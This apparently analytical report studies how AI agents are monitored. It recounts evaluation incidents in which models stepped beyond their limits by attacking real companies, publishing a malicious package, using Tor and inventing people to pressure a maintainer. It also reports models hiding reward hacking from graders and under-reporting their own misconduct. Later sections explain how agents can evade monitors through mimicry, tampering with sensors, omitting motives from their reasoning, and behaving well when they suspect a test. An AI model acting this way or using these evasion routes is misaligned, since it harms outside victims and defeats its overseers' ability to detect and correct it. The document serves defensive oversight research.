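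Google's system also uses a language model to examine suspicious activity, but Hugging Face's model had access only to the traces on the company's own machines, not to the agent's prompts or responses.

Hugging Face then had language models analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. Within hours, they produced a timeline and a list of the credentials the intruder had touched. The company could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model it used or who was running it. OpenAI's transcripts contained both answers, but nobody there was looking for them yet. The two companies made the connection by comparing evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation.

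Hugging Face first tried commercial models for this analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own hardware. Anyone who plans to use a hosted model as a semantic monitor should check for this problem first, since the filters are most likely to block the records that matter most.

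The intruder spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, which suggests that staffing caused at least part of the delay in responding. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### Whether reading the reasoning would have been faster

At the time of the breach, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring did not generally cover research runs like ExploitGym. The company has since extended it to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its most advanced models. OpenAI says the current system would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

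This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Some tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders, and OpenAI describes their reasoning about these attempts as highly explicit. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its monitors read. Written evidence also existed long before July. On May 12, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload a file it needed.

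In later reviews of millions of runs, OpenAI found that cheating and probing of the infrastructure had increased during the training that led to the main model involved. A monitor on the training runs might therefore have given a warning before the tests began.

But OpenAI made the claim after it knew what had happened and had improved its retrospective reviews to better recognize the kinds of behavior in this incident. A monitor that developers have adjusted after studying an incident should do well on that incident, just as Rahman and Tajdari's detector did perfectly on disguises in its training data. Such a monitor could do much worse on an unfamiliar kind of misconduct.

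OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate for this replay. ExploitGym agents are tasked with breaking into software, so they write about it in nearly every run. A monitor that pages staff at the first suspicious sentence might do so hundreds of times for agents that stay within the rules. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have flagged ExploitGym responses as unsafe, but they would presumably have flagged honest attempts at the test as well.

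A more convincing test would keep the monitor's instructions and threshold fixed, apply it to a large sample of earlier runs, including many with no known misconduct, and count all the pages it would have sent. Still, the replay shows that the transcripts contained the evidence and that OpenAI's current monitor can detect it.

Even a correct page might not have stopped the agents. "More than a day" means only that the page would have come by early July 10, and the port-sweep alert had reached staff 13 days before that. Staff understood much of what the agents were doing and let them continue. The more important change may be OpenAI's new rule that staff should pause the activity after a severe alert from the chain-of-thought monitor unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The same rule, applied to the port-sweep alert, would probably have stopped the run in June.

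Investigators who read the agents' reasoning can still disagree about their motives. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated the incident with OpenAI's cooperation and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on the message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI concluded that the agents wanted to find the solutions, whereas METR thought they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The disagreement would not have affected the decision to stop the run, but it matters for preventing another incident, because hiding the solutions would not stop an agent from looking for the scoring rules.

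### Incidents that waited for a search

OpenAI disclosed its incident on July 21, which led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 runs. It began on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error at a testing partner had left them connected.

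- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's web application. It stopped after realizing that the target was real.

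Anthropic initially reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. PyPI's automated checks caught the malicious package and removed it in less than an hour, but Anthropic learned of it only through the review.

For the review, Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the runs in which Claude might have had internet access, but the agent missed a batch of transcripts. Staff noticed this in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The missing batch contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems that January.

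Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%). Claude read those and found the four known incidents again but no others of similar severity. Finding all four is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 47%. All four incidents also came from the same partner's tests, and the first pass would have missed misconduct that involved no outside address.

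Simple telemetry could have caught all four much earlier. The environments were meant to have no internet access, so an alert on any connection to an outside address would have raised few false alarms. A port-scan detector might also have caught the research model's scan. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, which left plenty of time to intervene. Anthropic acknowledges that both it and its partner could have examined the network logs or transcripts more thoroughly.

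### Anthropic's incidents replayed through its monitors

Anthropic also tested whether monitors it used elsewhere would have caught the first three incidents. These included its offline monitor for internal agents, which reads the agents' reasoning, and auto mode's monitor, which does not.

| Incident | Offline monitor | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 attacks a company | Flags about 50% of actions during the attack | Blocks 55% of actions |
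| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | Flags about 1% of actions | Blocks 66% of actions |
| Research model breaks into an application | Flags the run, but only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused | Blocks 7% of actions |

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated, and the offline monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the agent's reasoning and gave the monitor only the user's messages, tool calls and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. This supports the decision to withhold the agent's prose from auto mode's monitor.

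By contrast, the offline monitor caught the research model's run only when it could read the model's reasoning. It flagged nothing when it saw only the tool calls and their results, possibly because these didn't make clear that the model had harmed anyone. Auto mode also did badly, perhaps because the run looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode's instructions allow. These replays suggest that running the offline monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would have caught all three incidents, though probably with more false alarms.

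The models' written reasoning also misled people. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, the company said it should not have drawn such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their own statements.

Anthropic changed its view after restarting Mythos 5 from points in the original run and editing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A monitor should not have been reassured by a written belief that had so little influence on what the model did.

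Two other results of the replay are weaker evidence than they appear. Anthropic's filters against cyber misuse would have blocked all three runs, but they reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. They would likely have blocked a run in which the agent behaved properly at the same point. Anthropic also reports that its new monitors for escapes from test environments reliably catch these behaviors, but it built them after the incidents, so this result has the same limits as OpenAI's claim.

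Milder misconduct is harder to find with telemetry. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a web tool

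Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact, but some cases involved websites of US government agencies, and Anthropic notified those agencies. Submitting a form is an ordinary web request, and connecting to a link shortener looks harmless unless the monitor has a record of the limit the agent was trying to avoid. A transcript would often contain that limit, along with the request the agent was working on.

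### Tor traffic at the UK AI Security Institute

On the morning of July 28, 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, and they ended all runs within an hour of the alert. The unauthorized activity had begun on July 25, so it went undetected for up to three days.

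AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so an outside connection was not a sign of trouble, although it would have been in Anthropic's tests. The agent's use of Tor to avoid some of GitHub's network restrictions stood out. An agent that had kept to ordinary web traffic might have continued longer. AISI says that the alert came from general security monitoring, and that a monitor designed for the test could have flagged or blocked the behavior sooner.

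The alert led the team to one run. AISI then used software to scan the transcripts of all 122 runs and had experts examine them, which brought the total to 19 unauthorized actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept its code.

A monitor that read the agent's reasoning would have found mixed evidence. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent concluding that "GitHub is genuinely real," but reports that it also seems to have believed the developers were part of the test. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, found that this belief may have made little difference. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was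 a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

People outside AISI recognized the danger from the agent's output, without seeing its reasoning or any telemetry from the test machine. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment.

In the tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, many of the agents that misbehaved had been unable to finish their task in the intended way. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. At Anthropic, several runs went wrong after the model failed to reach its fictional target. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, although agents also misbehaved when they had all the instructions they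 needed. A company with limited resources for monitoring could start by monitoring tasks that agents rarely or never complete.

### Comparing the incidents, and the ones nobody found

| Incident | First signal | Delay | Evidence in the other kind of record | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Firewall alerts | Not reported | Tool calls that led to the traffic | Suspected an ordinary breach, then matched timestamps |
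| OpenAI, message board | Staff sighting, then a port-sweep alert | Two weeks, then more than six | Agents' notes and explicit reasoning | Let the run continue |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Telemetry sorted by a language model at Hugging Face | Five days at most | Transcripts at OpenAI that identified the agents | Hugging Face removed the intruder; OpenAI made the connection later |
| Anthropic, four incidents | Transcript searches | Up to seven months | Connections from environments that should have had none | Stopped all cyber tests on the first day of the review |
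| AISI | Alert about Tor traffic | Up to three days | Reasoning that GitHub was real | Ended all runs within an hour |

The agents that telemetry exposed had mined cryptocurrency, swept a network, overloaded a service or used Tor. An agent that wrote subtly flawed code or a false report would not have set off any of these alerts, and so would be missing from the table. The table therefore does not show that telemetry detects misaligned agents better than semantic monitoring does.

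Successful semantic monitoring can also keep an incident out of the public record. If a monitor blocks an agent before it reaches an outside system, there may be no victim to notify and little reason to publish a report. For example, few of the cases that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents has flagged are public.

Differences in what companies disclose distort the picture further. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, and the other three from an OpenAI blog post. The counts reflect how much each company publishes more than how often its agents misbehave. Even Anthropic might not have found its four break-ins in 2026 if OpenAI had not disclosed its own.

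Reviewers could estimate how many incidents go undetected by reading a random sample of runs in full, whether or not a monitor flagged them, but the sample would have to be very large. Anthropic's first review found six runs with break-ins among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, reviewers would need to read about 70,000 random runs for a 95% chance of finding even one with a break-in. A language model could read that many, but the estimate would then leave out any incidents the model failed to recognize.

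## How each kind of monitor is evaded

An agent can evade behavioral telemetry by changing its actions or corrupting the record of them. It may only have to change what it writes to evade a semantic monitor. It doesn't need to do any of this if its harmful actions are within its permissions and look like ordinary work.

### Mimicry and its limits

Mimicry means doing harm through behavior that looks normal to the detector. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, gave it an exact definition. Let *A* be the set of system-call sequences that raise no alarm, and *M* the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. Mimicry is possible if and only if the two sets overlap:

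*A* ∩ *M* ≠ ∅

An attacker can usually reach a goal in more than one way, which makes *M* larger. But every sequence in *M* has to produce the harmful effect, so disguising the attack won't help if no sequence in *A* produces that effect.

Wagner and Soto tested this on pH, a descendant of Forrest and colleagues' detector, after training it on two days of downloads from a file-transfer server. They took an existing attack that pH detected and used a program to search for a version that would raise no alarm. No such version existed, because the attack opened an interactive session for the intruder, which required system calls that never appeared in the normal record.

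They then changed the attack's goal from opening a session to adding an account for the intruder. This time the search found a sequence with no mismatches, so no alarm threshold would have caught it.

The detector ruled out the attacker's first goal but not a substitute that Wagner and Soto thought would satisfy a typical intruder. The evidence is limited to one attack on one program with one detector. Wagner and Soto checked the attack sequence against a second detector without running the modified attack.

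pH left this much room because it ignored the arguments of each call and whether the call succeeded. Wagner and Soto advised designers to monitor both and to keep the record of normal behavior as small and precise as possible. A defender can also run their search, which took less than a second, to find the gaps in a detector before relying on it.

With agents, *A*, the set of sequences the detector accepts, is likely to be large. A detector that allows thousands of varied Python scripts accepts far more sequences than one trained only on file downloads. An agent also doesn't need to break into a program first, because it already runs programs as part of its work. But Wagner and Soto assumed an attacker who knows how the detector works and roughly what it treats as normal, and an agent may not know either.

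Some effects, such as the heavy computation that Rahman and Tajdari's GPU detector is meant to detect, have no harmless-looking equivalent. Whether other effects have one depends on the agent's permissions. If a build job can contact only the package registry, a stolen key can leave only through the registry, and whether that is possible depends on what the registry lets users store. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through such a service.

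Wagner and Soto also considered harm that requires no unusual system calls, such as a compromised mail program changing a word in outgoing messages. They saw little that a system-call detector could do about this, but thought the damage to the rest of the system would be limited. That limit is less reassuring for agents, whose main product is often text or code, because a false report or a missing access check can be the entire harm.

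### Sensors within the agent's reach

Tampering makes the monitor's record wrong, whereas mimicry leaves the record accurate and makes the behavior look ordinary. Zheng and colleagues designed AgentSight to monitor the kernel and the network because an agent can't open a file without going through the kernel or reach its language model without using the network. They call these boundaries "tamper-proof."

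A program has to ask the kernel to open a file, but anyone with full administrative rights over the machine can interfere with how AgentSight records and interprets the request. AgentSight uses eBPF programs to record requests and an ordinary background program to collect and interpret the results, and both run on the agent's own machine. The part that captures prompts and responses is even more exposed, because it relies on an encryption library inside the agent's own process. Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slows an agent down and tried it on a hijacked agent, an agent stuck in a loop and a team of agents, but none of these tests involved an agent that tried to disable it.

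In July 2026, MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, released a framework for *continuous remote attestation*, in which a machine repeatedly proves to an outside verifier that nobody has altered it. Fuhriman (2026), in *MITRE's New Framework*, describes its three layers:

- the hardware
- the software that was supposed to be loaded
- the running system, which should still match what the verifier approved

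eBPF sensors belong to the last layer. Linux checks an eBPF program when it loads, but an intruder with administrative rights or a kernel exploit can change the program afterward. Fuhriman reports security exercises in which malicious activity went unnoticed because someone had silently disabled the program that logged system calls. Fuhriman works for Invary, which sells this kind of runtime check and helped develop the framework, and gives no figures on how common the problem is. But the basic weakness is the one that led Garfinkel and Rosenblum to move their detector out of the monitored system in 2003.

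AgentSight's claim therefore holds for an agent with a restricted account on an intact kernel, but not for one that has administrative rights or gains them, as OpenAI's agents did on Artifactory.

An agent that takes control of a machine still can't alter the records of a sensor outside it. If the script in the failing build had full control of the build machine, it could falsify the list of files it had opened, but its traffic to 203.0.113.7 would still pass through the company's router. However, the router records too little to replace the sensor on the host.

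Host logs and router records are more useful together. Copying the host's log to another machine as it grows protects the entries already copied, and if entries suddenly stop arriving, that is a reason to raise an alarm. A sensor altered to omit certain events would keep sending the rest and so would not trigger this alarm, but the router's records might show a connection that is missing from the host's log.

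Monitoring has to be outside the agent's permissions, and putting it on another machine does not guarantee that. The concealment attempts that OpenAI observed never changed the logs its monitors read, but the agents did obtain credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Attestation can confirm that a sensor is intact, but a theft that looks like normal work will still look normal in the sensor's records.

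### Reasoning that never contained the motive

Semantic monitors can fail even when the record is complete and unaltered. One cause is that the agent never wrote down its reasons for acting, which can happen on easy tasks without any intent to deceive. A monitor can make up for this by also reading the actions, if it can interpret them correctly.

*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) gives an example of a monitor that failed. Zhou and Tao trained Llama 3.1, a small language model, on programming tasks with one visible test and several hidden ones. The model learned to cheat by writing code that passed the visible test but failed the hidden ones. Human reviewers examined 126 of these answers and found the visible test's answer built into the code in 82% of them.

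A second language model received the task, the visible test, the reasoning and the code, and rated how suspicious each answer was. It ranked cheating answers above others no better than chance. Most of the evidence was in the code it received, so the failure was at least partly due to the model's limited ability to recognize that evidence. A stronger model might have done much better.

### Training that removed the motive from the text

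Training can also teach a model to leave its motive out of its written reasoning, as Baker and colleagues found when they penalized a model for incriminating reasoning. Google later did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly, also applied to the model's written reasoning.

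According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61% over the course of training, while features of its solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

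These percentages have different bases. If shortcuts increased by 26%, as their signs did, the counts for every 100 initial shortcuts would be as follows.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | about 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | about 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

On that assumption, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. The model evidently used fewer telltale words per shortcut, so a monitor that counted those words would have shown a large improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts. At the end, a careful reader could still have found nearly two-thirds of them.

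Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the decline. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. But the affected run was small and did not contribute to any released model, and a difference between two runs could still be due to chance.

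OpenAI also accidentally graded some models' reasoning, with a milder result. Its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss of monitorability, although the company couldn't rule out harder-to-measure effects and expects that enough pressure would damage monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely agrees. The reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern about deploying those models.

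The amount of pressure may explain the difference between Google's result and OpenAI's, but a developer can't easily tell in advance how much is safe. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* reports that Anthropic made this mistake with the chain of thought in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. It argues that the model's reasoning is therefore much weaker evidence of its intentions, though the percentage alone doesn't show how much weaker.

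Chance affects evasion as well. Zhou and Tao also used monitors during training, lowering the model's reward when a monitor's score was high. Two of the three monitors measured how early in its reasoning the model settled on its final answer, because the cheat was available from the start. The third, a probe, measured activity inside the network. They trained the model three times with each monitor, changing only the random seed.

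| Monitor used in training | Typical score at the end | Share of answers that cheated in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Early commitment, five checkpoints | 0 | 16%, 88%, 94% |
| Early commitment, one checkpoint | 0 | 9%, 13%, 93% |
| Probe of the network | Nearly 0 | 95%, 96%, 97% |
| None | Does not apply | 98% |

With the commitment monitors, the final scores looked equally good whether the model cheated in a tenth of its answers or in nearly all of them. In the worst runs, the reasoning filled with generic planning that delayed the giveaway. The probe failed because Zhou and Tao had validated it at one point in the text but applied it at another during training.

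The hidden tests distinguished the good runs from the bad ones because they did not affect the reward and checked whether the code worked. A developer who trains a model against a monitor also needs a separate check of the model's behavior, since a low score from that monitor may mean only that the model has learned to produce low scores.

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not keep it open either. Zhou and Tao cite work in which a model's reasoning became less open, including on other tasks, even though developers supervised only its outputs.

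### Text that misleads the reader

A monitor may also receive plenty of text about the misconduct and still misinterpret it. Anthropic's offline monitor did this when it treated Mythos 5's talk of a simulation as true.

*Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) tested how candidly four models report their own misconduct when given a tool for reporting it to an AI or human monitor. The misconduct consisted of following a misleading hint, using a leaked answer, or tailoring advice to a demographic trait. GPT-5 read each full session and judged which cases deserved a report and how severe they were.

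When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases they should have. When reporting improved their evaluation, they filed more reports than there were such cases, but the extra reports were about minor matters. No model rated its own misconduct as highly severe. For instance, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rated one case as minor that GPT-5 had put in the highest category.

The models also preferred lenient reviewers. When Golchin and Wetter offered junior, senior and lead human monitors, the models sent the junior one the most reports of the three and the lead almost none. When models chose the AI monitor, they tended to justify the choice by citing its efficiency, which the tool descriptions never mentioned.

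None of this proves that the model intended to deceive, because it may have misjudged the severity, and GPT-5's verdicts may be wrong. But a company that used an agent's own severity ratings to decide which alarms people read first would put some of the worst cases last.

Withholding the agent's prose, as auto mode does, protects the monitor from misleading explanations, but it doesn't help if the motive was never in the text or if training removed it. The monitor needs better evidence about actions in the first case, and the developer has to change the training in the second.

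### Agents that suspect a test

Developers estimate a monitor's detection rate by running it on misconduct in tests. This becomes difficult when the agent can tell it is being tested. OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioral alignment tests.

An agent that behaves well because it suspects a test gives neither kind of monitor anything to detect, since its actions during the test are harmless. If an operator uses these runs as the baseline for "normal" behavior, that baseline may differ from what the agent does later in ordinary use.

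If the agent's reasoning mentions a suspicion that it is being tested, the operator can discount the result. But training can suppress such remarks, as it can any other statement in the reasoning. If developers penalized remarks about being tested, the agent might still recognize tests but stop mentioning them.

Agents that suspect a test don't always behave better. In the incidents at Anthropic and AISI, models attacked real targets despite this suspicion. When suspicion does improve behavior, reviewers can partly avoid the problem by checking random samples of real work, where the agent has less reason to suspect a test. But they will find few bad cases to score the monitor on.

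### What evasion costs the agent

An agent can usually change its wording easily. In Zhou and Tao's worst runs, the delaying text did not stop the cheat from working. Some models also have considerable control over how their reasoning looks. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a benchmark of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark didn't exist yet. This ability removes one obstacle to hiding something, though it is not evidence that a model does so.

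Hiding incriminating reasoning from a monitor can still be hard when the agent needs to write that reasoning out. If Korbak and colleagues are right that models have to do this on hard tasks, an agent that leaves out the incriminating steps may also fail at the task. The shortcut in Zhou and Tao's experiment required almost no thought, so it is weak evidence about whether an agent could hide a long and difficult plan.

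An agent that changes the effects of its actions to evade a monitor may fail to achieve its goal. Training a model requires computation, and sending a key to an outsider requires some connection to that outsider. The same constraint applies to tool calls, even though they are text, because the harness has to carry them out. A semantic monitor that reads tool calls is therefore harder to fool than one that relies on the agent's explanations.

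| What the agent wants | Hiding it from telemetry | Hiding it from a reader of the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| A secretly trained model | Expensive, because the computation has to happen | Cheap if the transcript shows only that a script started |
| A stolen key | Depends on which connections the machine allows | Requires a believable reason, or a script whose text the reader never gets |
| A payment that breaks a company rule | Free, because the agent is allowed to make payments | Hard if the reader knows the rule and the facts |
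| A deliberate flaw in code | Free, because saving it looks like any other edit | The flaw has to pass for a mistake |

Telemetry has an advantage in the first two rows but not in the last two. When an agent is already allowed to make the payment or edit the code, *A* and *M* overlap without any effort by the agent. Narrower permissions are the most direct remedy, because they force the agent to do something that telemetry can distinguish. If the agent needs the permission for its job, the operator must rely on a reader who understands the job.

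### Evading both at once

Evading both monitors is at least as hard as evading the harder of the two, because the agent needs a single course of action that neither one flags. Whether it is even harder depends on how evading one monitor affects the agent's ability to evade the other.

Evading one kind of monitor sometimes makes the agent easier for the other to catch. Suppose the agent in the failing build could send the key either directly to an outside address or through a service that the company uses. A good explanation might persuade a reader to accept the direct connection, but a network sensor with a list of approved addresses would still flag it. The sensor would not flag an upload to the approved service, but a reader might ask why a dependency repair involved uploading anything. Using both monitors therefore covers both routes, unless the developer had also asked for an upload to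 that service, which would make the second route look ordinary to both.

Adding a second monitor doesn't make evasion harder when the same disguise works against both. For example, an agent might leave out an access check in a way that looks like an honest mistake, or make a payment that its permissions allow but that breaks a rule the semantic monitor wasn't given.

The second monitor also adds little if it examines only what the first has flagged, as in Google's system for detecting anomalous agents, or if both share a weak point. For example, if the transcript and the system-call log are both on a machine the agent controls, the same administrative rights may be enough to falsify both. Two monitors are much harder to evade together if each examines the agent's work independently and at least one keeps its records where the agent has no rights.

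## Linking what the agent said to what the system did

If an agent publishes an announcement but reports leaving it as a draft, a monitor can catch the discrepancy only if it can match system events to that agent, and ideally to the model output that led to each one. Neither match is obvious from the raw records, because a machine runs many programs at once and system calls don't include the text that prompted them.

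### How AgentSight makes the link

AgentSight collects both kinds of record on the machine where the agent runs. The agent and its model exchange encrypted messages over the network, so AgentSight uses eBPF probes to copy each message just before encryption or just after decryption. These probes attach to two functions in common encryption libraries such as OpenSSL. Other eBPF probes record when programs start, open files and connect to the network. A filter in the kernel tracks the processes that descend from the agent and discards records from other processes.

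AgentSight then links events to model responses through three signals:

- **Process ancestry.** In the failing build, `python3` descends from the agent through `bash`.
- **Closeness in time.** AgentSight links a response to events that follow it within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. The start of `python3` would probably fall inside it.
- **Matching text.** File names, addresses and commands in a response may reappear in later system calls. The model wrote 203.0.113.7 into the script, and the same address appears when the script connects.

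Process ancestry links an event to the agent, but not to a specific response among the perhaps hundreds the agent has received. The time window can identify the response, but the script ran for 1.4 seconds, so it could open its connection after the window has closed. Matching the connection's address to the text of a response can still link the two despite the delay, unless the script reads the address from a settings file or several responses mention the same address.

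Zheng and colleagues write that the signals together "definitively" establish cause, which is too strong. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime system for agents, makes a more careful claim about the links in that system. The links record which model call led to which tool call and system event, and flag missing evidence, but they don't show that the meaning of the text caused the action. In the failing build, a link would lead from the connection back to the response that contained the script, but it would not show whether the model wrote the script because of planted text, a mistake or an aim of its own.

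After AgentSight links the events, it gives them to a second language model and instructs it to act as a security analyst. The model returns an explanation and a confidence score. In the test where hidden instructions on a web page led an agent to send out the machine's account file, AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave a high attack score because the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal.

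Zheng and colleagues also measured how much AgentSight slowed down Claude Code, running each task three times with and without it.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The overhead is low enough for everyday use, but there is much less evidence that AgentSight detects misconduct. Only one of its three case studies involved an attack, and AgentSight could have caught that one even if its true detection rate were about 5%. The paper gives no false-alarm rate and doesn't compare AgentSight's links with a list of correct ones.

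The case studies also don't show that the second model needed the links. The agent had received the hidden instructions and issued the harmful command, so a monitor that read only the transcript might have caught the attack too. A fairer test would give one model the transcript, another the system events, and a third the linked record, all from the same harmful and harmless runs.

### When the agent has already exited

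Linux has a scheduler, cron, that runs commands at set times. Bao and colleagues describe an agent that writes a malicious script, adds an hourly cron job for it and exits. An hour later, cron starts the script, which connects to an attacker's computer and gives the attacker a command line on the machine.

AgentSight can't link that connection to the agent. Cron started the script, so its process doesn't descend from the agent, and the kernel filter discards its events. Even without the filter, the delay would be thousands of times longer than the time window.

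AgentLoupe, which Bao and colleagues built to solve this problem, attaches a label to what the agent touches. When an agent sends its model a new, independent prompt, AgentLoupe creates a numbered label in the kernel. The label then spreads according to fixed rules. (A socket is a program's end of a network connection.)

| Event | Effect on the label |
|---|---|
| A labeled process starts another process | The new process inherits the label |
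| A labeled process writes a file | The file receives the label |
| A process opens or executes a labeled file | The process receives the label |
| A labeled process connects or sends data through a socket | The socket receives the label |
| A process receives data from a labeled socket | The process receives the label |

In the cron case, the agent's label passes to the script and the schedule file. Cron receives the label when it opens the schedule file, and the process that runs the script inherits it. The connection to the attacker therefore carries the same label as the prompt from an hour earlier.

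Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on this attack and on one that spanned two sessions. In the second attack, an agent wrote an instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file that coding agents read for guidance, and an agent in a later session followed it and ran an unauthorized command. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. In both cases, a language model read the linked record and assigned a threat level of 5, the highest reported, with confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90.

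These cases show that a label can survive a delay and a change of session, but Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often AgentLoupe makes a false link or misses a real one. AgentLoupe keeps the labels in kernel memory, so a restart between writing the script and running it would erase them unless they were also saved elsewhere.

AgentLoupe increased the time an agent took by 4.5% for understanding a repository, 8.0% for writing code and 7.7% for compilation. On the same machine, AgentSight increased these times by 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%. With label spreading switched off, AgentLoupe's overhead fell to 1.7%, 3.1% and roughly zero, so most of the overhead comes from maintaining the labels. The differences are approximate because the number of model calls varies from run to run.

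### When everything is linked to everything

AgentLoupe's rules could link a lot of unrelated activity to the agent. Once cron opens the agent's schedule file, cron carries the label. Under the inheritance rule, it could then pass the label to every job it starts afterward, so a nightly backup would appear to come from the agent. If the backup program wrote to a shared log, the next program to open that log would also receive the label.

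Provenance researchers call this dependence explosion. Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar trace it to long-running programs and to files that many programs share (*Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics*). In an example from *HOLMES* (2018), a web server under attack writes to its error log, and someone in an unrelated session later displays the log. The graph then connects that harmless session to the attack.

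*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, by Lee, Zhang and Xu, shows how hard it can be to trace an event to its source. Their test user visited 11 websites in 29 minutes, one of which delivered a malicious program. The resulting graph linked the browser to 225 network connections. Closeness in time, one of the signals AgentSight uses, pointed to the wrong connection, because the one nearest to when the browser saved the file was to Google.

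*A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) reports that such graphs can grow to more than a million links, and cites a survey of technical managers who wanted between 10 and 100. By that standard, the 37 merged events in AgentSight's injection case would be manageable, but the 3,153 from its case study of six cooperating agents would be too many.

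One remedy is to divide a long-running program into smaller units. Lee, Zhang and Xu found that all 94 long-running programs they examined spend their time in loops that process one request or event after another. Treating each pass through the loop as a separate unit made the graphs about 41 times smaller in three case studies, with less than 1.4% overhead.

An agent's harness has such a loop, and AgentLoupe divides it by starting a new label at each independent prompt. One visitor's request to a web server usually doesn't affect the next, but an agent's prompt can include the earlier conversation, so planted text from one request may influence the agent several requests later. AgentLoupe therefore records a reference from the new label to the old one. It also prevents older labels from replacing newer ones, blocks labels from other sessions and logs the transfers it refused.

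Labels can also expire. *Marlin* (2024) removes them after a set time or number of steps, and AgentLoupe lets users set a time limit. Expiry reduces false links but brings back the problem with AgentSight's window on a longer scale, because a label that expires after a day can't be used to explain a job that runs a week later.

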